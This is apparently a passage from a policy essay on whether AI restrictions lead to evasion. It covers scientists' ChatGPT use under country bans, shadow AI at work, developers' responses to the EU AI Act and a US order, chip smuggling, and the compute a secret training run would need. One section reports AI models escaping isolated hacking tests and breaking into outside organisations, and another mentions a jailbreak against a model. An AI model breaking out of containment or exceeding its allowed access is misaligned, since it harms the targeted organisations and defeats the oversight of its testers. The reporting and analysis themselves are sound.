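Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how many scientists used ChatGPT anyway. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the originals from the polished versions. This was easier because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In tests, the classifier was right about 97% of the time for biology and medicine, and 94% for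 a second collection, mostly computing, physics and mathematics. They applied it to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. They counted a preprint as coming from a restricted country only if none of its authors had legal access to ChatGPT.

By August 2023 about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT. The paper's summary says that use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which must mean percentage points. In August 2023 the estimated rate was 22.3% for preprints from China and 11.1% for those from countries with access, so the Chinese rate was about double. The researchers' detailed estimates, which allow for differences between subjects and months, vary a good deal:

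| Gap between restricted and permitted countries, in percentage points | First ten weeks | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language, all fields | −0.7 | +2.2 |

All three gaps for the whole period are statistically significant, but none in the first ten weeks is. The restrictions may still have slowed some people down at first. When Bao and colleagues classified the computing, physics and mathematics preprints by the country of the first or last author alone, early use was lower in restricted countries by a statistically significant 2.5 to 2.9 points. But in these fields, the classifier had produced fewer false alarms for restricted countries even before ChatGPT existed (2.8%, against 4.5% elsewhere), which could explain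 much of the early shortfall.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective. High use does not prove this, because scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from ChatGPT and might have used it even more if OpenAI had let them. The researchers therefore made the Asian comparison in the table, which sets restricted countries against places such as South Korea, where scientists presumably need as much help with English. The gap of 2.2 points is much smaller than the gap in biology and medicine, so the need for English probably explains a good part of that larger gap. Still, use in the restricted countries was no lower than in similar countries with access, which would be unlikely if the restrictions were very effective.

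The main weakness is that more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the Asian comparison is largely between China and its neighbours. Greater pressure on Chinese scientists to publish in English, for example, could hide a real effect of the restrictions. Chinese chatbots also complicate the later figures. The first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023, after the gap had appeared, so it cannot explain all of it.

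The measure also counts a scientist who used ChatGPT to polish one abstract the same as one who used it all day, so restrictions could have cut total use without changing the share of abstracts written with its help. Polishing an abstract takes only a few minutes of access, and sellers soon offered accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through other countries. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block traffic from places it did not serve.

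Bao and colleagues did not ask scientists whether they thought the restrictions were unfair. Some may well have resented an American company for shutting them out, but that resentment should have been strongest at the start, when there was little or no gap. The gap opened over the following months, which fits somewhat better with the gradual spread of a useful tool and of ways to reach it.

### Unapproved AI at work

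Many employees use AI in ways that their employers forbid or do not know about, a practice often called shadow AI. The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

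Among employees who used AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, including 13% who had done so only rarely. Of the same group, 61% had at some point avoided revealing that they used AI. Hiding AI use does not necessarily break a rule, since an employee may conceal permitted use for fear of looking lazy.

The survey seems at first to show that bans backfire. Inappropriate use, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI:

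| Employer's position on generative AI | AI users reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Banned | 67% |
| Has a policy | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the survey's violation rate leaves out employees who obey a ban by giving up AI. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 60 of whom use AI. It bans generative AI, and 45 of the 60 stop using AI altogether. Of the other 15, ten break the ban and five use kinds of AI that the firm still allows. The survey would record a violation rate of 67%, even though three-quarters of the users had stopped and only a tenth of the staff were breaking the ban. Employers may also be more likely to impose a ban after catching staff misusing AI, in which case the misuse led to the ban.

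The survey gives some clues about motive. Seventy per cent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer. Only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 56% of users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Almost half worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Employees who don't know whether AI is allowed are unlikely to be using it in protest against a ban.

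Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 said that staff used unapproved AI, and some estimated that as many as 80 or 90% of people did. One interviewee admitted using it to prepare a technical report.

The managers gave ordinary reasons for this. AI saved time on reports and emails, and everyone already had it on their phones. Approved tools arrived late or worked less well, partly because some organisations budget in cycles of four or five years. Some executives were openly enthusiastic about AI, which staff took as permission to experiment. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that most of the use was not deliberate evasion. However, managers have some reason to describe their own staff kindly,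 and the researchers did not interview ordinary employees as a group.

Several managers preferred monitoring AI use to blocking it because they feared that a ban would push people onto personal devices, where the organisation could not see what they were doing. This is the argument that AI bans drive work underground, on a small scale. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked such tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. The block may have worked, but the organisation would not necessarily know what staff did on their phones, so the interviews don't show whether blocking stopped unapproved use or only hid it.

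Many of the organisations provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and some blocked public tools only after providing one. Managers thought this reduced unapproved use but did not end it. Some people had got used to ChatGPT before any policy existed, and others found the approved tool worse. The pattern is similar among doctors. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, an analysis of physicians' written survey answers, found that they used unauthorised AI mainly because their organisations had no approved and accessible alternative. It also mentions curiosity about the technology.

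Liu, Shan and colleagues surveyed 340 full-time employees and found that inadequate company AI made them more frustrated with the tools they had but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI. The two feelings had different effects on unapproved use. Frustration with a bad tool is a kind of grievance against an employer, but it would disappear if the tool improved, and employees can feel it without thinking the rule against unapproved AI is unjust.

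### Fear of judgement, weak enforcement and fairness

People may also hide AI use because of what colleagues or teachers would think of them. Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 consultants and other professionals in Turkey. The strongest predictors of hiding AI use were anxiety about disclosing it and fear of looking less competent. People with adequate official tools hid their use less, and those who found their employer's policy clear were more likely to disclose it. Mizrak and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they cannot show what caused what. For example, hiding AI use may make people anxious about disclosing it.

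Students describe similar pressures in *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of university AI rules. Some said they preferred to hide their AI use when admitting it might lower their grades. Their willingness to comply depended on the likely penalties and on whether anyone enforced the rule. One described a course that banned AI but had no apparent way to check for it. Where an instructor accepted AI and asked students only to acknowledge using it, they treated disclosure as routine.

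An explicit ban can still change what students plan to do. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective American college where more than 80% used AI for their studies. The 634 students in the analysis said how likely they would be to use AI under different policies, and an explicit prohibition lowered intended use by 39 percentage points. Students may overstate their obedience in a survey that their own college paid for, and they may not act as they intend. But the drop is large for a rule that many courses can barely enforce. The survey also found that 19.2% of students misunderstood the college's AI rules, so some violations are probably accidental.

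None of this research measures how strongly a belief that an AI rule is unfair predicts secret use. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a conceptual review, states that students' conduct depends partly on how fair and legitimate they think using AI is, but it does not estimate the size of the effect. It also concerns the fairness of using AI, and a student who thinks using AI is fair may still accept the university's right to forbid it.

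A better study would ask employees or students whether they thought a ban was fair and whether they had a say in it, then measure their AI use from computer records rather than self-reports. It would also have to compare people who had equally good approved tools. Otherwise, staff who lacked a useful tool might both resent the ban and break it, and researchers could attribute the evasion to resentment when the missing tool caused it.

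For now, convenience, poor or missing approved tools, fear of embarrassment and weak enforcement can explain much of the hidden use, even if users don't resent the rule. Unfairness may also contribute, particularly where an employer bans a tool that competitors' staff are free to use.

### Using a model and building one

Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that they had seen nobody secretly running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, even in workplaces where unapproved AI was widespread. Most staff were just chatting with public models. At a few organisations, employees had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and managers typically found out when the builders wanted colleagues to use them. A group that had secretly trained a powerful model would similarly risk discovery if it tried to sell the model or take credit for it, though it could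 keep the model for its own use.

The motives would also differ. A scientist who uses a foreign connection to polish an abstract with AI risks almost nothing, so saving a little time is reason enough. A company would need a much stronger reason to hide the development of a frontier model. An employer can reduce secret use by offering staff a decent approved chatbot, but a regulator that halts frontier training has no such substitute, because a developer who wants the most capable model will not be satisfied with permission to build a weaker one.

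## How AI developers have responded to legal restrictions

Large AI developers have so far mostly complained about legal restrictions in public and then complied with them. Evading a rule is harder for them than for an employee who opens a forbidden chatbot, because a company that trains frontier models has known offices, large data centres and customers it wants to reach. There is no public record of any large developer described below moving a project abroad or hiding one to escape a rule, though a well-hidden project would leave no such record. Most of these rules also required only paperwork or testing and let the work continue. Companies might respond differently to a ban on training.

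### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

In May 2023, while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the draft would overregulate. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after his first remarks, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

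Leaving the EU would have been expensive for OpenAI, and The Decoder (2023) commented that the company had never intended to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers. Altman had told Reuters he had heard that the draft AI Act was "going to get pulled back", so he may have expected legislators to give way. A month later, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that documents showed the company had lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

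Even if OpenAI had carried out its threat to leave Europe, no development would have gone underground. The company is based in California, so leaving would have cut off European customers without moving or hiding any training.

### Signing and refusing the EU code

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty when they show that they comply with the AI Act.

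Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (Legal60, *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*). The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI had hinted two years earlier that it might leave Europe.

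Meta and xAI were protesting openly and lawfully. They still have to obey the Act, but must prove their compliance another way. Their protest is what Valerie Braithwaite calls resistance, the posture of someone who still wants the authority to behave better. A company that planned to break the Act secretly would have had a good reason to sign the code, just as Iraq and Libya had reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

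In July 2025 the leaders of 46 large European companies also called for a two-year pause in applying the Act, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules (PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'*). They had an interest in saying so, but Chappidi and Singh also list a lack of regulatory guidance among the reasons that organisations drop AI projects. In June 2026 the EU's member governments gave final approval to a slower timetable, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems now start in 2027 and 2028. The companies' request may not have caused the delay, but companies that lobby openly and get some of what they want have less reason to break the rules.

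### The first European investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first fines may be for incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had broken into three organisations during similar tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given Claude access to the real internet (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

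The Commission asked both companies for information and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. It had not yet imposed any penalty.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and some lawyers argue that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the Commission fines the companies on this interpretation and they consider it too broad, the case will test Sherman's defiance theory better than any protest so far, because the companies will actually have been punished.

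The investigations could also discourage disclosure. A developer that sees others investigated after reporting an accident might conceal its own accidents, even if it operates all its laboratories openly. The companies that did report may not have done so entirely voluntarily, since the organisations their models attacked might have found out anyway.

### Avoision under the AI Act

Yew and colleagues group the ways a firm might sidestep the EU AI Act according to how much of the law each one avoids. A firm can try to stay outside the Act, for example by keeping a product off the EU market. It can accept that the Act applies but claim an exemption. Or it can accept most of the Act and arrange to fall into a category with lighter duties.

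A company might use the AI Act's exemption for AI built solely for scientific research to keep a model in a research programme for years while learning things that help it sell other products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules, under which it killed about 330 whales a year. The AI Act was still new when they wrote in 2025, and they found little documented avoision of it, so their scheme is largely a prediction.

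*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) gives some idea of how smaller developers have reacted. The researchers searched for mentions of the Act in Hugging Face's public repositories, which hold models, datasets and small applications. The search covered more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to early September 2026. Two people then read every match. Many were false matches, mostly because the search term "AIA" is also the language code for Arosi.

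The search found 2,000 matching description pages, and about 1,500 genuine mentions remained after the researchers removed false matches. Fewer than one page in 2,000 mentions the Act. Those that do mostly claim to comply or say who is responsible for complying, and few explain how. Some state that the Act does not apply because the model is not general-purpose. That could be avoision, but it could also be correct, since many models on the site do only one narrow task.

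Developers who do not mention the Act may still be complying with it. They can publish the required information without naming the law, and the Act imposes fewer requirements on free open-source models. Many people who upload to Hugging Face probably have no duties under the Act or have never thought about it. Such widespread indifference would worry a regulator who wanted to restrict open-weight models, but it does not suggest resentment, since people who felt wronged by the law would presumably have mentioned it more often.

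### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing to a ban on a frontier model was a US government order that lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received the order, which required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

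Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, which the order did not require. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so most of the details come from Anthropic.

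Anthropic complied under protest. It said that the letter included no specifics about the security concern, and that officials had described a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards, only verbally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thus accepted the government's authority but thought this use of it lacked procedural justice.

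*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that, before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, Anthropic turned down a request it disagreed with, then complied within hours when ordered. Its opinion had not changed, so the order's legal force must have outweighed its disagreement.

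Anthropic also had a financial reason to comply. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale. Deterrence and self-interest are therefore enough to explain why Anthropic complied, although it may also have felt bound by the law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the restriction ended. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted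 the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. According to 9to5Mac, the letter lifting the controls cited the company's agreement to look for security risks and report malicious activity. In the laboratory games, people who felt distrusted stopped doing more than the rules required, but Anthropic offered the government more help after the order than before it. The company may not have felt free to refuse after losing its best product for 18 days.

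The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, although Altman publicly criticised the government for choosing who could have access.

Both companies lost sales, but neither had to stop developing anything. They could continue training models in their own data centres, so they had little to gain by hiding work. The order could have a quite different effect on a company that has to abandon its research.

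### Whether customers moved to open-weight models

Several commentators expected the order to push customers towards open-weight models, which governments cannot switch off. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) thought the order would help Chinese models in particular. Customers who switched would not be breaking any rule, but the US government would have much less control over the models they used.

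*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, tested the idea with usage data from the OpenRouter service. The table shows each developer's share of the text users sent. The order came late in the second week.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic, June 2026 | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
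| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The post concludes that GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. But the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly after the order, from 67.6% to 65.8%, so GLM probably gained mainly at the expense of other Chinese models. Z.ai had released a new version within days of the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have attracted customers anyway. The post's starting figure of zero for GLM also looks wrong, because its own daily data imply that GLM already had between 1 and 2% of traffic.

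Anthropic also did not lose much business on OpenRouter. Total traffic was growing, and Anthropic's share of it went from about 4.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in the week before it released Fable to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

American companies had started switching to Chinese models months earlier. According to Quartz (2026), these models had received more than 30% of American companies' OpenRouter traffic every week since early February, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An analyst at OpenRouter said that the Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less than the leading American ones. Some companies may have wanted a backup after Fable disappeared, but lower prices were already leading them to switch.

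Companies that do not use OpenRouter changed less. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports figures from the payments company Ramp. Among Ramp's business customers that pay for AI, the share using platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic gained the most of any developer in July, reaching 43.5% of businesses. According to Chen and Soni, worries about data security also limit American companies' use of Chinese models.

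The usage data do not confirm that the order caused a shift to open-weight models. They also cannot rule out that a longer restriction would cause one, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have come to depend on it.

*Quantitative Analysis* tracked comments on two large discussion sites and found that users' anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and declined over the next two weeks. By early July, more of the criticism concerned Anthropic, which had brought Fable back with usage limits and stricter filters.

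### A proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

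A broad definition of a precursor could cover products that people already use. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, has also objected to the bill, so the opposition is not limited to people who would lose money. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI.

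Prison sentences would put engineers personally at risk for working on a secret project, whereas a company can absorb a fine as a business expense. Engineers would have a strong reason to report such a project or refuse to join it, though those already involved would also have more reason to keep quiet. For now, developers can only argue about the bill. The experiments on speed limits and phone bans suggest that they may resent it more while its passage is uncertain than they would if it became settled law.

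### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies do not always keep promises they made willingly. In 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

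A company with a low score may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence, especially if the promise concerned security measures. Where companies did fall short, the likely reasons are cost and the lack of any penalty. Resentment of an unfair rule cannot explain it, because the commitments were voluntary.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), while smaller research projects continued. Like the biologists in 1974, the company accepted a pause that it had designed itself. The pause was short, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a long or costly halt, even one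 they had helped to design.

Companies have also let outsiders watch their work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but cannot block them. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups the following month, though it can ask them to delay publication. Evaluators who talk to staff every day are more likely to hear about an undeclared project than inspectors who visit only declared sites, as in Iraq. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would not agree to one.

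### Whether researchers and the public want AI rules

Surveys suggest that AI specialists do not reject regulation in general. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 American AI experts, published in 2025, more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Fewer worried that it would go too far.

This result does not show that the experts would think a particular ban fair, since a researcher can want stricter safety tests and still object to a limit on compute. The survey also did not ask about a duty to obey, the part of legitimacy that Pósch found to affect compliance with the law. Many of the experts were from outside the companies that train frontier models, and executives at those companies would decide whether to comply.

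Specialists who want stronger rules could still make secret work harder, because they may not keep quiet about it. A better survey would describe a specific restriction to staff at frontier AI companies, vary the account of how the government decided on it, and ask whether they would report a colleague who broke it.

### Threats to leave as a lobbying tactic

A company that wants a weaker law gains by threatening to leave whether or not it means to go, so warnings about AI rules are hard to judge. Breton's charge of blackmail fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 well. The company threatened to leave while the law could still be changed, dropped the threat within two days, and was lobbying to weaken the law at the time.

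Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In spring 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the world that May but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data-protection authority. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new open-weight models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. These cases mostly concerned privacy law, and the companies released or restored at least two of the three products after addressing the regulator's concerns.

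Altman may have sincerely feared that OpenAI could not meet the draft's requirements, and also threatened to leave Europe in the hope of changing them. How much a company would lose by leaving is a better guide to whether it will leave than how strongly it complains. Meta could withhold a free model from Europe and lose little in the short term, whereas OpenAI would have given up paying customers across the continent.

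In all three cases the companies withheld a product from customers and kept developing it elsewhere, as they had before. Europeans lost access to useful tools, which is a drawback of regulation, but the companies announced what they were doing and did not have to hide their work. To support the claim that restrictions drive AI development underground, opponents would need examples of developers who continued forbidden training in secret or moved it to a country with weaker rules.

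## Whether advanced AI could be developed in secret

No government has yet forbidden companies to train frontier models, so there are no examples of developers disobeying such a ban. The claim that a ban would drive AI underground is a forecast. Nora Belrose made a well-known version of it in 2023, and Nick Bostrom made another in 2026.

Belrose expected any realistic pause on AI research to leave out some countries. Illegal laboratories would then appear inside the countries that had paused, using computing power in other countries to avoid detection. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories abroad, perhaps working remotely from home. Enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. Belrose thought illegal laboratories would care much less about safety than legal ones, but said parts of this forecast were probably wrong.

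*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. Work might go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Countries might sign a treaty and then cheat. Bostrom calls such outcomes "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities.

Bostrom also distinguishes three kinds of pause, which carry different risks of secret work. A developer that is ahead of its rivals could stop voluntarily and spend its lead on safety. That pause would end when a rival caught up, and there would be no rule to evade. A government moratorium is riskier, partly because it could last too long or exempt the military. A strictly enforced international ban would leave nowhere to continue the work, but it might become permanent or oppressive. If enforcement were loose,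 development would continue in countries that refused to join and in covert programmes run by those that had signed. Bostrom is more favourable to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Neither argument depends much on resentment. The governments Belrose describes want wealth and military power, and her illegal laboratories take advantage of weak enforcement. The cheating states Bostrom describes are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each could think a treaty fair and still gain by breaking it. If Belrose and Bostrom are right, better detection would do more than fairer rules to prevent secret AI development.

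### Replies from supporters of a pause

The campaign group PauseAI accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that some work might go underground, but argues that authorities could detect at least part of it by tracking sales of AI chips. It adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from uncooperative states. Companies would also lose their commercial reason to develop a forbidden model, since they could not sell it.

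The point about business is persuasive for companies but not for governments, which do not need customers. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China that the leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking, and that this gave China more reason to steal them. A government could want a secret model for the same advantage. The chip supply chain may also become harder to control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, but China is trying to produce nearly every part of the chain itself.

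Belrose's laboratories would also have trouble renting chips anonymously. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer could still split its work among several providers, or choose one whose government did not ask for the records.

One supporter of a halt has argued online that driving AI research underground would be a good thing because the research would progress much more slowly. On this view, each discovery depends on the one before, and thousands of researchers now share their results. An isolated group would have to make every discovery itself, without revenue or investors.

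This is a good argument about small illegal groups if nobody else is publishing. If some countries stayed outside the ban, a secret laboratory could read their papers. A state programme could also employ thousands of scientists, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, though secrecy would limit how much they could tell one another. Cutting off chips would slow such research less than one might expect, because many improvements in training methods need only small experiments. In one early sample, researchers developed about two-thirds of such improvements with less computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100s, chips that date from 2022.

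### AI chips smuggled to China

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the nearest thing to a real test of whether people evade limits on AI hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade can observe so little of it.

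American prosecutors have brought several cases:

| Announced | Goods | Outcome when announced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips exported; two further shipments stopped | Four people charged in Florida |
| December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly exported | A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty; authorities seized over $50 million in goods and cash |
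| March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion sold to a South-East Asian company, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

The Texas case involved roughly 5,000 chips, assuming a price of about $30,000 each. If prosecutors are right about the March 2026 case, a single network may have moved more than 10,000 chips in a few weeks, so the lowest estimate for 2024 looks too low for later years.

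The Chinese government calls the U.S. chip export controls illegitimate. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and its officials regularly accuse the United States of using national security as an excuse to hold China back. These are open protests, like the lawsuits over encryption. Chinese companies tend to describe the controls as a practical problem. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

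Demand explains the smuggling better than resentment does. Chan said in written testimony to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies had less compute than their American competitors because of the controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital. Buyers who need chips will pay well above the normal price, which attracts traders. Several of the people charged live in the United States and had no obvious grievance against the rule. American legislators who studied the problem also blamed weak enforcement and small penalties.

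Low legitimacy may still make export rules easier to evade. A Chinese engineer probably feels no duty to obey an American export rule, and Chinese officials have little reason to help enforce it. Smugglers therefore meet less resistance in China than they would if China had agreed to the rule, for example by signing a treaty. Smuggling would still be profitable under a treaty.

The smuggling also does not show that anyone is developing AI in secret. The smugglers hide chip shipments from the American authorities, but a company in China can legally train a model on those chips and advertise it.

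### What a secret training run would need

The number of chips needed to reach a limit on training compute is the limit divided by the number of operations each chip performs during the run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. Over 100 days, each chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power, or 1.3 kilowatts each.

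*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set limits on training. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last two columns of the table apply the calculation above to the proposed bans.

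| Proposal (all 2025) | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 380 MW |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 380 MW |

A secret project could use fewer chips by training for longer. It would need about 80,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year.

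Recent frontier models are near the top of this range or beyond it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The chips smuggled in 2024, by the middle estimate, would have been roughly enough for that run if they had all been H100s in one place, but they went to many buyers. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that pace continued after Grok 4, a frontier run in late 2026 would need about a million H100s for 100 days. They would draw 1.3 gigawatts, about as much as the hidden Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang, though newer chips would need less.

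### Finding a hidden data centre

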